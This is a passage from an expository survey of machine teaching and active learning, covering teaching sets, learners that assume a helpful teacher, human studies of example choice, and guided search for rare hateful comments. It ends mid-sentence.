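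Zhu and colleagues call a teacher who may attach any label to an item a *lying teacher*, and one who must use the correct label an *honest teacher*. The honest teacher needs more examples here. After *n* copies of the honest example at *x* = 1, the ridge learner's slope is 2*n*/(*n* + 1), so it takes 99 copies to reach 1.98, and the slope never reaches exactly 2. If the teacher can choose items farther from zero, a single honest example at *x* = 10 also gives 1.98.

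A false label works only on the learner the teacher designed it for. If a team later trains a least-squares model on the same data, the model will learn a slope of 4 from the label 4. A false label is also useless for a learner that keeps a strict version space, because it eliminates the target.

If the teacher knows that the learner uses ridge regression but doesn't know λ, no finite training set guarantees the exact slope. The teacher can test the learner by giving it an example and asking for a prediction. If the learner sees the true label 2 at *x* = 1 and then predicts 1 there, λ must be 1. Zhu and colleagues consider predictions with random noise, for which the teacher would need several such tests to estimate λ.

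### How realistic the assumptions are

The first assumption is that the teacher knows the concept. Zhu and colleagues argue that such a teacher can still have reason to train a model, because people often have knowledge they cannot transfer directly, like the moderator's unwritten rule. A geologist, for example, can classify rocks but has to show students samples to pass on that ability.

This is a good reason to teach by example, but it also makes the very small teaching sets less impressive. To choose 0.619 and 0.621, the teacher has to know that the threshold is close to 0.62. A moderator who can only judge one comment at a time doesn't know that number. They could find the right pair by binary search, but they would have to make about ten judgements to give the learner two labels. The saving is more genuine on the interval task, where a moderator who remembers one positive example can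 show it to the learner, which then doesn't have to search blindly for one.

The target concept might not exist yet. *Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* is a framework in which a person and a robot pursue an objective that only the person knows. An Alignment Forum post, *learning known information when the information is not*, objects that people do not have one complete objective, but several partial models of the world with clear preferences within each. On this view, a full objective emerges only when something combines these. If a concept is like this, there is nothing definite for a teaching set to single out.

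The second assumption is that the teacher knows the learner. *Toward In-Context Teaching* (2024) tested how much this knowledge affects the choice of examples. In one task, the teacher had to teach the rule "greater than 2" to a simulated student who believed it was "greater than 4". Only the numbers 3 and 4 can reveal the mistake, because the two rules agree on everything else. The language model GPT-4 tended to show such examples early when it was told what kind of student it was teaching. Without that information, it still showed them earlier than a teacher choosing at random would. A probabilistic method called ATOM, which had to infer the kind of student, showed them about as early as a similar method that was given this information.

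People usually have to discover how a learner works by watching it. *Intuitiveness in Active Teaching* recreates this situation with 800 users, who taught an algorithm to colour a map by labelling individual points. The researchers did not explain the algorithm, but users could see its current boundaries drawn over the correct map. The researchers had made each map by training the same algorithm on eight labelled points, so those eight points were always enough to reproduce it exactly, though users never saw them.

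The third assumption is that the learner can represent the concept. Suppose a buyer would accept a cheap used car or an expensive new one, but nothing in between. A learner that considers only single price intervals can't express this. If the buyer labels $10,000 as acceptable, $20,000 as unacceptable and $30,000 as acceptable, a strict version space has no rules left. A more tolerant learner would settle on a wrong rule. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, describe the same failure in robots that learn from people's physical corrections. Even methods that track uncertainty fail, because they calculate which available objective is most likely to be right without checking whether any of them is.

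A teacher can sometimes expand what the learner can represent. *Teaching a Minimalist Machine to Discover Recursive Programs for Arithmetic* (Magiera, Wiebel-Herboth and Jäkel, 2026) describes a program that starts with no knowledge and learns short logical rules from labelled examples. It can use each rule it learns to build later ones. The teacher first gives examples of simple relations, such as which number comes next, and works up to addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. The rule for addition depends on an earlier rule for moving one unit from one number to another, so the number of examples needed to teach addition depends on what the program has already learned.

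### Learners that assume a helpful teacher

So far, the learner has used each label without considering why the teacher chose that item. A learner that takes the choice into account can learn more from the same example. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this with two equations:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

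$$P_{\text{learner}}(h \mid d) \propto P_{\text{teacher}}(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

Here *d* stands for the examples, *h* is a concept and *P*(*h*) is how plausible the learner found that concept before seeing them. In the first equation, the teacher favours examples that would lead the learner to believe the right concept. A larger α makes this preference stronger, and α = 0 means the teacher picks at random from the examples that fit the concept. In the second, the learner favours concepts for which a helpful teacher would have chosen these examples. Each equation depends on the other, so the model starts from random examples and applies the two equations in turn until the answers stop changing.

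For example, suppose a hostility filter must learn which of two equally likely rules is correct, "block ranks 4 and 5" or "block rank 5 only". The teacher is allowed to show one comment that should be blocked, and picks one ranked 5. Both rules fit, so a learner that ignores the teacher's choice gives each a probability of 50%. But a teacher who wanted to block ranks 4 and 5 could have shown a comment ranked 4, which would have ruled out "block rank 5 only". With α = 1, the learner's belief in "block rank 5 only" rises to 75% after one round of this reasoning, 83% after two and 87.5% after three, and it approaches 100% as the rounds continue.

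Shafto and colleagues tested the model with a "rectangle game". Eighteen students saw rectangles on a screen and clicked on points to help an imagined learner work out where each rectangle was. The computer marked each point as inside or outside. When the students chose two points, they strongly preferred the points the model predicted. After an adjustment for area, 87% of the positive examples were in the corners of the rectangle, and 97% of the negative examples were in the band closest to its edge.

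Other students had to guess a rectangle from two points. They tended to draw a rectangle with the points in its corners if they believed a teacher had chosen two positive examples, but not if they had picked the points themselves. These results show that people can produce and interpret helpful examples when the concept is a visible shape. However, no real learner took part, and a moderator's concept is much harder to see.

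A learner needs fewer examples if it assumes that the teacher is choosing them to be helpful. A learner that ignores how the examples were chosen needs six to identify a rectangle on a grid exactly, with positive examples in two opposite corners and a negative example just outside each side. If it assumes that the positive examples mark opposite corners, it needs only those two. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) applied this idea to regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of text strings. People taught the patterns by giving strings that did or did not match, and a learning algorithm did better when it assumed the teaching was helpful than when it did not.

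This kind of reasoning could make the teaching dimension meaningless. If teacher and learner agreed in advance that the tenth comment in the archive stands for the tenth rule on a list, one comment would be enough to teach any rule, whatever label the comment had. Learning theorists call this *collusion* and try to define teaching in ways that exclude it. Zhu and colleagues describe two measures that exclude collusion, the recursive and the preference-based teaching dimensions. In both, teacher and learner share an order of preference over the concepts, and the teacher only needs to rule out those the learner would prefer to the target.

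Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Teacher-Aware Learning*, extended the approach to learners that adjust numerical parameters step by step, as neural networks do. In each round, the teacher gets a random batch of perhaps 20 labelled items and picks the one that would bring the learner's parameters closest to the target. This isn't always the item the learner gets most wrong. Suppose a learner's slope is 0, the target is 2, and an example at *x* moves the slope to 0.2*x*². The learner is most wrong at *x* = 5 if the batch has items at 1, 3 and 5, but that example would overshoot to 5. The teacher should choose *x* = 3, which moves the slope to 1.8, while *x* = 1 moves it only to 0.2.

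An ordinary learner adjusts its parameters using only the example it is given. A teacher-aware learner also considers which target would make that example a better choice than the others in the batch, and adjusts its parameters toward that target too. Yuan and colleagues prove that it learns faster than the ordinary learner under mild assumptions, and they also found an advantage with human teachers. The teacher doesn't need to know about the extra reasoning and can choose examples as if for an ordinary learner.

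A learner can also correct for a teacher's wrong assumptions about it. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, the teacher wants to teach a slope of 1, assumes λ = 1, and gives the label 2 at *x* = 1. The actual learner has λ = 2 and would learn a slope of 2/3. If it knows what the teacher assumed, it can work out that the teacher meant a slope of 1 and change the label to 3, which produces that slope.

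### When the learner is wrong about the teacher

*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (2017) argues that robots should interpret people's actions as teaching, because people who read each other's actions this way draw stronger conclusions faster. Milli and Dragan (2019) asked in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* what happens if the person is not teaching.

In their example, a robot watches someone walk along a pavement and must work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a person who is just going somewhere is equally likely to take either route, while a person who is teaching would walk on the grass to show that it is allowed. The robot initially considers it equally likely that the grass is allowed or forbidden. A *literal* robot, which assumes the person is not teaching, concludes that there is still a one in three chance that the grass is allowed. A *pedagogic* robot, which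 assumes the person is teaching, concludes that the grass is forbidden. If the person was just going somewhere, the pedagogic robot is certain without good reason.

Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is never less costly than the opposite one. Let *U* be the payoff that person and robot share, such as how accurately the robot learns the objective. *H*₀ is a person who is not teaching, and *H*₁ is one who is teaching a literal robot. *R*₀ is the literal robot, and *R*₁ is the pedagogic one. The proof compares the pairings one step at a time:

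1. A person who teaches does at least as well with the pedagogic robot as with the literal one, because *R*₁ is the best response to teaching: $U(H_1,R_1) \ge U(H_1,R_0)$.
2. With the literal robot, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who doesn't, because the teaching person has adapted to that robot: $U(H_1,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_0)$.
3. A person who isn't teaching does at least as well with the literal robot as with the pedagogic one, because *R*₀ is the best response to that person: $U(H_0,R_0) \ge U(H_0,R_1)$.

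The last two steps imply that a literal robot with a teacher does at least as well as a pedagogic robot with a non-teacher.

They then used data from an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid of coloured tiles. Each of the three colours was either safe or lost the player points, so a robot had to infer which of eight possible sets of rules applied. In one condition, people were told only to score points. In the other, they were told that a learner would watch and that they would also receive the points the learner scored. As the proof predicts, the pedagogic robot was significantly less accurate when it learned from people who were not teaching than the literal robot was when it learned from people who were.

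Surprisingly, the pedagogic robot had no advantage even when people were trying to teach. It did slightly worse than the literal robot, though not significantly. One reason is that the model of a teaching person was the better description of only 70% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture of people, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points, while the literal robot's hardly changed. This explains only part of the result, since the simulated pedagogic robot was still ahead. Giving the pedagogic robot a model that better predicted people's behaviour did not help.

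The experiment used demonstrations, but the proof also applies to labelled examples. In the hostility filter above, a moderator might label a comment ranked 5 because it was the first hateful one they saw. A learner that assumes the moderator chose the example carefully would become nearly certain that rank 4 is acceptable. A literal learner would still assign both rules equal probability and could wait for another label.

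### When the teacher's knowledge is out of date

A teacher can also be wrong about what the learner has already learned, especially if several people teach it. In Mirenzi and Admoni's example, a household robot is learning to set the table. One family member teaches it where the mug goes while another is away, and the second person later wastes time teaching it again.

One learner estimates a person's preferences as a list of numerical weights, from pairs of arrangements in which one is better than the other. In simulations, a learner that chose its own pairs needed about 1.6 rounds per weight to reach a fixed accuracy. Teachers who always knew exactly what the learner believed needed about 0.8. When four teachers took turns without seeing each other's examples, they needed 1.1.

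Mirenzi and Admoni had the learner report what it had learned at the start of each teacher's turn. The learner kept an estimate of what each teacher thought it knew, and chose the statement that would correct the most errors. This reduced the figure to about 0.95. A simpler statement that summarised the learner's average belief helped with 10 weights, but not with 20 or more.

In the same paper, 101 people taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup, taking turns with an ideal simulated teacher whose examples they could not see. The corrective statements led to better final results than either no statements or the simpler summaries, but the effects were small. The robot improved more from people's own turns with the corrective statements than with no statements, but not significantly more than with the summaries. Participants also completed rounds in which the robot chose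 the questions, but the paper does not analyse these. The evidence that teaching halves the number of rounds therefore comes only from simulated teachers.

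## How well people choose examples

People who choose all the examples themselves often stop before the learner has enough. In the two main experiments below, the share who taught a simple concept completely ranged from 21% to 61%. More people succeed when they get instructions on what to show, or when the learner asks questions after the first few examples.

### Optimal, seed and naive teachers

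Suh and colleagues sort teachers, all of whom label correctly, into three types by the examples they choose. An *optimal teacher* gives a smallest teaching set and no other examples. A *seed teacher* doesn't do this but gives at least one positive example from each separate region of positive items. Everyone else is a *naive teacher*, including people whose examples give the learner no information.

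The table gives the number of labels each kind of teacher needs in the worst case. TD is the teaching dimension, AL is the number of labels active learning needs, and AL_B is the part of AL used to search blindly for a first positive item.

| Who chooses the items | Optimal teacher | Seed teacher | Naive teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | TD | no limit | no limit |
| The learner | AL | AL | AL |
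| The person first, then the learner | TD | TD + (AL − AL_B) | TD + AL |

A person working alone can go on labelling forever without teaching the concept. Suppose the threshold is 0.62, and the teacher labels 0.62 as positive, then 0.81, then 0.905, each time halving the distance to 1. Every label is correct and every item is new, but the learner already knows from the first label that everything above 0.62 is positive. The later labels add no information, and the threshold could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.62. "No limit" also covers a person who stops because they wrongly believe they have taught the concept.

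The last row describes mixed-initiative training. The person can label up to TD items of their choice before handing over to the learner, which then runs active learning from those examples until it can guarantee the required accuracy. If the teacher is optimal, the learner needs no more labels. A seed teacher's examples let it skip the blind search. After a naive teacher, it may have to start from scratch, but the person has used at most TD labels, so the total is at most TD + AL. Since TD is never larger than AL, that total is at most twice what active learning needs alone.

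On the interval task, with an interval 0.01 wide and a tolerated error of 0.001, the last row comes to 4, 26 and 226 labels. A seed teacher, who needs to know one positive example but not where the boundaries are, is therefore enough to achieve most of the possible reduction in labels.

The learner has to know the teaching dimension (TD) to decide when to take over from the person. TD is easy to determine here, because it is 2 for almost any threshold and 4 for almost any interval. Nobody can calculate it for a hate speech filter, so a real system would need some other rule for ending the person's turn.

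### Teaching a robot a car price

Suh and colleagues tested the theory on 481 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each person taught an imaginary robot which car prices were acceptable. In one version, prices ran from $10,000 to $30,000, and those up to $19,000 were acceptable. In the other, prices ran from $500 to $1,500, and those from $1,260 to $1,360 were acceptable. The robot had to identify the limit or range to the dollar. The researchers told participants that the robot already knew to look for a limit (or a range), and asked them to use as few examples as possible.

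Each person was randomly assigned to choose all the prices, answer the robot's questions, or choose first and then answer questions. Some groups also got advice on how to teach. Because the theory assumes correct labels, the analysis leaves out everyone who mislabelled a price (13 people in the limit task and 46 in the range task). The results below are for people who got no advice.

| | Price limit | Price range |
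|---|---|---|
| Size of the smallest teaching set | 2 | 4 |
| Robot chooses: labels needed | 14 | 26 |
| Person chooses: gave exactly a smallest teaching set | 12 of 38 (31.6%) | 12 of 37 (32.4%) |
| Person chooses: gave more than necessary | 11 of 38 (28.9%) | 3 of 37 (8.1%) |
| Person chooses: stopped too early | 15 of 38 (39.5%) | 22 of 37 (59.5%) |
| Person first, then robot: average labels | 6.6 | 13.1 |
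| Person first, then robot: gave exactly a smallest teaching set | 19 of 38 (50.0%) | 12 of 31 (38.7%) |

Everyone who shared control finished, using about half as many labels on average as active learning. In the range task, the robot needed 14 questions to find its first acceptable price. A person could make that search unnecessary by giving one example.

Sharing control doesn't seem to have made people better at choosing examples. Among those who worked alone, 20 of 38 (53%) began with a smallest teaching set in the limit task and 15 of 37 (41%) did in the range task, slightly higher percentages than in the shared condition. But 8 of the 20 and 3 of the 15 then added examples the robot didn't need. Shared control helped because the robot kept asking until it had enough examples and then ended the session.

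The exclusions make active learning look better than it is. The 481 people were split into 12 groups of about 40, but only 20 remained in the group that answered the robot's questions about the range, so roughly half of that group probably mislabelled at least one price. A learner with a strict version space can't recover from a wrong label. The figure of 26 labels therefore applies only to people who make no mistakes.

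### Labels as a measure of effort

In the range task, people labelled 17.3 prices a minute (about 3.5 seconds each) when the robot asked, and 2.8 a minute (about 21 seconds each) when they had to think of the prices themselves. At those speeds, 26 answers take 90 seconds and four well-chosen examples take 86, so needing 6.5 times fewer labels saves almost no time. The average sessions were also close, at 63 seconds with questions and 56.5 seconds without. They were shorter than 90 and 86 seconds because averages of speeds and times don't multiply exactly, and because many people who chose the prices gave fewer than four. The sessions without questions also achieved less, since most people stopped before the robot could identify the range.

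By this measure, choosing an example is worth the time if it replaces more than about six questions. It easily does when the learner would otherwise need a long blind search, but it may not when the learner already has a positive example and only needs to locate a boundary. But the ratio of six comes from a task where people typed prices into a box. Finding an instructive comment among millions takes much longer than thinking of a number, though judging a comment also takes longer than comparing two prices. Suh and colleagues expect choosing to get harder with more complicated items, because people may not know all the regions where positive items lie.

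People also mislabeled more of the prices the robot chose (4%) than of the prices they entered themselves (2.2%), even though the task was unambiguous. Suh and colleagues suspect that people pay less attention to items they didn't choose, which would fit the faster answers, but they didn't test this. At those rates, 26 questions produce about one wrong label on average and four chosen examples produce about 0.1, a difference that label counts also leave out.

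### The order in which people teach

In the car task, the best examples lie at the boundary. Khan, Zhu and Mutlu (2011), in *How Do Humans Teach*, found that people start away from the boundary when they teach a more natural concept. They asked 31 people to teach a robot which objects a person can pick up with one hand. Each participant first arranged photos of objects along a ruler, from a building at one end to a toothbrush at the other, and labelled each one graspable or not. They then held up cards and told the robot the labels, using as few cards as they thought necessary. The robot followed movement with its gaze, and the participants didn't know that it learned nothing.

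Nobody started near the boundary. Twenty people began with the object they had rated most graspable, six with the least graspable and five with something else. Most said they wanted to start with clear cases. Fourteen people alternated between clear positive and clear negative examples and gradually moved towards the boundary. Another fourteen worked along the ruler from one end. The other three people showed only graspable objects, and all three were in the group that could also explain their choices in their own words. The average sequence had about eight cards, while the smallest set that could teach the concept had two.

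Khan and colleagues show that this can be the best strategy if the learner doesn't know which feature matters. Suppose each object has several features scored from 0 to 1, and it is graspable if the first feature is at least 0.5. The learner considers thresholds on any single feature and picks at random among the rules that fit. The teacher shows one positive and one negative example, equally far from 0.5 and a distance *w* apart on the first feature. If *c* is the total distance between them on all the other features, the learner's expected error is

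$$R = \frac{w}{w+c}\cdot\frac{w}{4} \;+\; \frac{c}{w+c}\cdot\frac{1}{2}$$

The first term covers the case in which the learner picks a rule about the right feature, which is then wrong on *w*/4 of objects on average. In the second, it picks a rule about an irrelevant feature and is wrong half the time. A larger *w* makes the first case more likely but the rule less precise. The error is smallest when

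$$w = \sqrt{c^2 + 2c} - c$$

If there are no irrelevant features, *c* is 0 and the teacher should start at the boundary. With ten features, *c* is about 3 and the best *w* is 0.87, so the teacher should start near the two extremes. The expected error is then 44%, compared with almost 50% for two examples at the boundary. Further examples rule out most of the irrelevant features, so *c* falls, and the best *w* drops to about 0.65 by the fourth example and 0.21 by the eighth. The people who started at the extremes moved toward the boundary in a similar way.

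The theory predicts that people will start at the boundary when only one feature exists. Khan and colleagues left testing this for later work, but the car task comes close to a test because price is a single number. In that task, 20 of 38 people began with the two boundary prices. However, they may have got the idea from reading in the instructions that even one dollar over $19,000 was too much.

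### Instructions that improve teaching

In *Eliciting good teaching from humans for machine learners*, Cakmak and Thomaz (2014) tested whether people teach better when told what to show. In the largest of four online experiments, 160 people taught a robot to recognise a type of cartoon face. For example, a face was "angry" if it had raised outer eyebrows and a downturned mouth, whatever its other features. The faces had 8 or 16 variable features, of which 2, 4 or 8 determined the type. People could test the robot at any time, and it answered "Not sure" unless all the rules in its version space gave the same answer.

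Half of the 160 people received no advice, only a promise of extra pay for whoever trained the best robot with the fewest examples. Of these 80, only 17 gave enough examples to identify the concept, and one of those 17 used the smallest possible number. The other 80 received a recipe for the smallest teaching set, which has the same form as the one for the conjunctions described earlier. They were to show two angry faces that differed in every irrelevant feature, then change the relevant features one at a time to make faces that weren't angry.

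With the recipe, 41 of 80 people identified the concept, 17 of them with the smallest possible number of examples. Once people had given as many examples as an optimal teacher would need, the robot could correctly classify 82% of all faces on average, compared with 39% without the recipe. People with the recipe also finished sooner. But 57 of the 80 reported no problems with it, so many must have made mistakes without noticing. People had the most trouble with the non-angry faces, because they lost track of the original face or of which features they had already changed.

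Most learners have no such recipe, so the other experiments used a rule of thumb, which was to vary the positive examples and pick negative ones that are almost positive. With the same faces, this advice helped less than the recipe, partly because it didn't tell people how many examples to give. In an experiment on telling polar bears from other animals, 40 people chose from 50 photos, and those given the advice had a more accurate learner after five examples. The difference later disappeared because everyone could label enough of the small pool. When another 40 people drew examples of the Greek letter alpha with a mouse, the advice also raised accuracy at the end of the session.

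The hardest part of the recipe is varying the remaining features one at a time, but a program can do this itself because it requires only a good memory. Someone who knows the concept can safely change all the irrelevant features at once, whereas a learner that tried this and got a negative answer wouldn't know which change was responsible. Cakmak and Thomaz tried this division of labour in 2011. People gave the first two examples and then pressed a button to get questions until the learner had none left. All ten people in this group taught the concept completely, with the smallest possible number of examples or close to it. A group that could request questions but had no advice on the first two examples did worse.

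Suh and colleagues also tested two kinds of advice in the car task. One showed people the smallest sets of examples that would teach other prices. The other, used only when people taught the range, was a tutorial with quizzes on how each example narrows down the robot's options. Both increased the share of people who taught optimally, and the tutorial increased it more. Some people who saw only the sample sets seem to have copied the pattern without understanding it, which would help them little in teaching a different learner.

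A learner's requests can also train the person teaching it. In *Active Robot Curriculum Learning from Online Human Demonstrations* (Hou, Eiben and colleagues, 2025), 26 people used a joystick to show a simulated robot arm how to push a cube past an obstacle. They chose the starting positions for ten demonstrations, gave ten more from positions the robot requested, and then chose the positions for another ten. For half the people, the robot's requests went from easy to hard, while for the rest, it requested demonstrations in situations where it was most uncertain.

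People who got easy-to-hard requests answered them in less than half the time needed by people whose robot asked where it lacked confidence, and had a median of 5 failed attempts instead of 11. About 62% of them noticed the pattern in the requests, compared with 8% of the uncertainty group. When the robot then learned from positions people chose, its success rate rose by a median of 15 percentage points in the easy-to-hard group and zero in the uncertainty group. This difference doesn't show how much the requests improved people's teaching, because each group's demonstrations went to a different learning algorithm, and the uncertainty group's algorithm rarely learned the task from anyone's demonstrations.

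### Wrong beliefs about the learner

People can choose badly because they misunderstand what information the learner already has. In the car task, some thought the robot needed a typical price as well as the boundaries. One person gave all four prices needed to identify the range and then added its midpoint. In a pilot, another entered every acceptable price. The extra labels are wasted, but the robot still learns the right range.

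Other misunderstandings keep people from teaching the concept. The robot in the limit task treated every price below the limit as acceptable, but one person thought it was learning a range and described giving it the lowest and highest acceptable prices. With only those two examples, the limit could still be anywhere from $19,000 to $30,000.

Many of these choices would make sense with a human student. In the face experiment, people often changed one irrelevant feature at a time, which is easier for a person to follow but slower for a program that tracks every feature. Cakmak and Thomaz point out that such examples may be optimal for some other learner. *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners* (2020) cites evidence that people teach simple concepts to each other almost optimally, but warns that teacher and learner are more likely to be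 mismatched in complex settings.

Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, studied how people choose examples for human students. They asked 24 adults to pick one, two or three pictures to teach imaginary trainees about a species of alien whose members varied gradually between two extremes. With one picture allowed, the most popular choice was the midpoint, in 26% of trials, though choices overall were no more typical than chance would predict. With two, people favoured the extremes, and with three, the most popular choice was both extremes and the middle. People in the car task who added a middle price to the ends of the range followed the same pattern.

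Watching a learner doesn't always correct a teacher's wrong beliefs about it. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Grounding Insight*, analysed 816 statements by people who had watched programs learn by trial and error. Observers often took exploration for random behaviour or concluded that the program wasn't learning, although such programs can learn a lot from failed attempts. A teacher who thinks the program isn't learning may change an approach that is working. Hilpert and colleagues propose a signal that would show when the program has learned something, but they have tested it only in simulation.

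People can also find teaching easy and still leave gaps. In *Interactive Program Synthesis for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (2025), 20 people taught a system soccer tactics by acting them out and describing them. Nineteen found the system easy to teach, but its programs were about 17% more complete on average after they saw what it had learned and corrected it, usually only once.

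Studies that replace the person with a program can show what well-chosen examples could achieve, but not whether people would choose them. *Stop replacing salt with sugar!* (Kondylidis, Rafanelli and colleagues, 2025) reports that a system for substituting recipe ingredients needed 100 examples to reach half the performance it achieved with the full training set of about 50,000. But software took those examples from an existing dataset and put them in a strategic order that was not meant to imitate human teachers. *Integrating Iterative Machine Teaching and Active Learning into the Machine Learning Loop* (Mosqueira-Rey, Alonso-Ríos and Baamonde-Lozano, 2021) reports that teaching and active learning complemented each other when combined, but the teacher was also a program, and it had access to the target from the start.

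### Typical examples and modern learners

In the car task, once $1,260 and $1,360 are labeled acceptable, every price range consistent with the labels includes the prices in between, so labeling a typical price doesn't help the robot. Typical examples can help modern classifiers, which don't keep a strict version space (the set of all hypotheses consistent with the labels).

One reason is the problem Khan and colleagues describe. Suppose a moderator picks two comments just either side of the boundary, with hostility scores of 0.619 and 0.621. The comments also differ in length, topic and many other features. If each of these is a random number between 0 and 1, the comments differ by about a third on each, on average, but by only 0.002 on hostility. A support vector machine trained on this pair would sort comments almost entirely by irrelevant features. If the moderator picked a clearly friendly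 comment and a clearly hateful one, their hostility scores would differ by nearly 1, and hostility would have the most influence on the sorting. The ideal boundary pair would match on everything except hostility, but a person searching an archive is unlikely to find one.

Experiments on programs that select examples have had similar results. *Uncertainty Herding* (2024) cites findings that choosing the items a model is least sure of can be much worse than choosing at random when labels are few, presumably because the model's uncertainty estimates are still unreliable. *Fermat ProbCover* (2026) also recommends starting with representative examples. *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026) distinguishes typical examples, which help while uncertainty estimates are unreliable, from examples spread widely over the pool, which often work best with a small to moderate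 number of labels. Examples the model is unsure of usually become most useful later.

People's choices resemble these early strategies. Qiu and colleagues compared participants' choices with those of several selection rules that used pretrained image models. Rules designed to represent the whole category matched people's choices better than a rule that picked the most typical pictures. The study was small, used one-dimensional categories and no negative examples, and didn't train a classifier on the pictures people chose.

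Typical examples can also do harm. A learner might average the examples of each class and put the boundary halfway between the averages. If the teacher labels $19,000 acceptable and $19,001 too expensive, the boundary is correct. If the teacher then adds $10,000 as another acceptable price, the average acceptable price drops to $14,500 and the boundary to about $16,750, so the learner rejects cars the buyer wants.

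Starting with clear, varied examples is often reasonable with a modern learner, but it is a mistake to keep adding them once the remaining errors are near the decision boundary. It is hard to tell when to switch to borderline examples, since *Uncertainty Herding* finds that there is often no clear line between having few labels and having many. Mixed-initiative training suits this order, because the person can supply clear cases while the model's uncertainty is still unreliable, and the model can select borderline ones later.

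## Searching for rare cases and the bias it leaves

When only one comment in a thousand is hateful, most of the work of training a filter is finding hateful comments. People can often find them with far less effort by searching than by labeling the comments an active learner selects. However, people find the kinds of hate speech they think to search for, and testing the filter on examples from the same searches won't reveal the kinds they missed.

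### Why a model is not uncertain about a kind of case it has never seen

Uncertainty sampling can overlook a new kind of insult because a filter trained on no examples of it may confidently classify it as acceptable. Meanwhile, the learner can keep selecting other comments for labelling. Suppose every hateful comment labelled so far contains a slur. The filter may give a comment that quotes a slur a 50% chance of being hateful, so the learner selects it. The label slightly improves how the filter handles slurs, and the learner then selects another comment of the same kind. The pool may contain enough of these to use up the whole labelling budget.

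A class with no labelled examples is even harder to find, because the model doesn't have that label among its options. *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (Hartford, Leyton-Brown and colleagues, 2020) points out that standard classifiers cannot be uncertain about classes they have never observed. Its example is the word "bass", which refers to music far more often than to fish in online text. A classifier trained only on musical uses will confidently label references to the fish as music too.

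The same thing can happen when the model has seen both classes. Van Tulder and Loog (2022), in *On the reusability of samples in active learning*, describe the *missed cluster problem*, in which the first examples come from two neighbouring groups. The model draws a boundary between those groups and keeps requesting labels for items close to it. It never requests labels from groups farther away, even if they would show that the best boundary is somewhere else. More requests don't help, because the same rule picks each item.

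### Guided learning

Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, worked on this problem at AdSafe Media, which rated web pages so that advertisers could avoid objectionable content such as hate speech and pornography. Between one page in 10,000 and one in 10 million was positive, depending on the category. They proposed *guided learning*, in which people search for examples of each class instead of labelling pages that a learner selects.

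They tested it on six text datasets. Two were the company's own, on adult content and on weapons. Three came from a web directory, with pages about science, news or games as the positives, and the last was a set of newsgroup posts, with those about science as the positives. The datasets had between 20 and 200 negatives for every positive. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that the model scores a random positive above a random negative, which is 0.5 for a model that guesses.

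Guided learning, with half its examples from each class, far outperformed uncertainty sampling and a committee method designed for rare classes. On the newsgroup posts, uncertainty sampling improved quickly at first and then stalled for long periods. Attenberg and Provost tracked where the model ranked each positive post and found groups of them that it confidently classified as negative. The learner reached these only after it had run out of posts it was less certain about. Some groups remained unexplored even when the model looked very good by AUC.

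To test rarer classes, the researchers removed positive pages from the science dataset until negatives outnumbered them 10,000 to one. At that ratio, neither random nor uncertainty sampling could reliably find a single positive page in 10,000 labels. Guided learning still did better, but it soon ran out of positives because a set of 130,000 pages contains only about 13 at this ratio.

But these experiments simulated the person searching with a program that drew items at random from each class, using labels it already had. Attenberg and Provost acknowledge that a real search might do better if the first results are especially instructive, or worse if the search engine and the person both favour the same few kinds of page.

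In *Active Learning with Unbalanced Classes & Example-Generation Queries*, Lin, Mausam and Weld (2018) ran a more realistic test with 4,000 news headlines that crowd workers had found on the web. These probably differed from the test headlines, as they would in practice. Guided learning still performed well when positives were very rare, while active learning learned nothing at the highest ratios of negatives to positives.

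### When to search and when to answer questions

Searching usually takes more effort than labelling. On the newsgroup data, guided learning and uncertainty sampling gave about the same improvement per unit of cost when finding one example cost as much as labelling eight. Attenberg and Provost say that outside workers could find several hundred positive pages, each at only about twice the cost of labelling a page, but expect later pages to cost more to find.

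The advantage of searching depends mainly on how rare the class is. Lin and colleagues paid $0.03 for each label and $0.15 for each example found by searching. If 2% of items are positive, labelling random items costs $1.50 per positive example, ten times as much as searching. If one in 1,000 is positive, each positive example costs $30. At these prices, labelling random items is cheaper only when more than 20% of them are positive.

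A team can also start by searching and switch to active learning once the model knows roughly where the class is. Attenberg and Provost suggest this rule:

1. After each batch of found examples, estimate the model's accuracy by *cross-validation*, which repeatedly trains on part of the labelled data and tests on the rest.
2. Fit a smooth curve to these estimates to see how much accuracy each additional unit of cost is buying.
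3. When the slope of the curve falls below a chosen threshold, stop searching and switch to uncertainty sampling.

On the newsgroup data, when one search cost as much as eight labels, this switching rule reached an AUC in the high 0.9s at far lower cost than either method alone. Lin and colleagues found that its slope estimates could be so inaccurate that it switched much too early or much too late, and that it did not clearly improve on searching throughout.

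Their alternative keeps a running estimate of what each method costs per positive example and uses the cheapest, with a bonus for methods it has tried less often. On health headlines with 999 negatives for each positive, it began with queries, which were cheap but found almost no positives. It then switched to searches, and returned to queries once the classifier had learned enough to find positives itself. Across four topics and six ratios, it beat the fixed-threshold rule by an average of 14.3 points on a measure of accuracy over the whole budget. But it treats every positive example as equally useful, so it would keep paying for near-copies of examples it already has.

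Lin and colleagues also paid workers $0.10 to change a positive sentence just enough to make it negative. This resembles the earlier advice to pick negatives that are almost positive, but it was never the best use of the money. When positives were rare, taking random items and assuming they were negative worked better. This cost nothing, and the assumption was nearly always right.

### What one search is worth in theory

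Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues (2016), in *Search Improves Label for Active Learning*, give a mathematical account of this advantage. Their learner can make two kinds of request. LABEL is the ordinary query, which asks for the label of one item. SEARCH gives the person a version space *V* and asks for a mistake that all its rules share:

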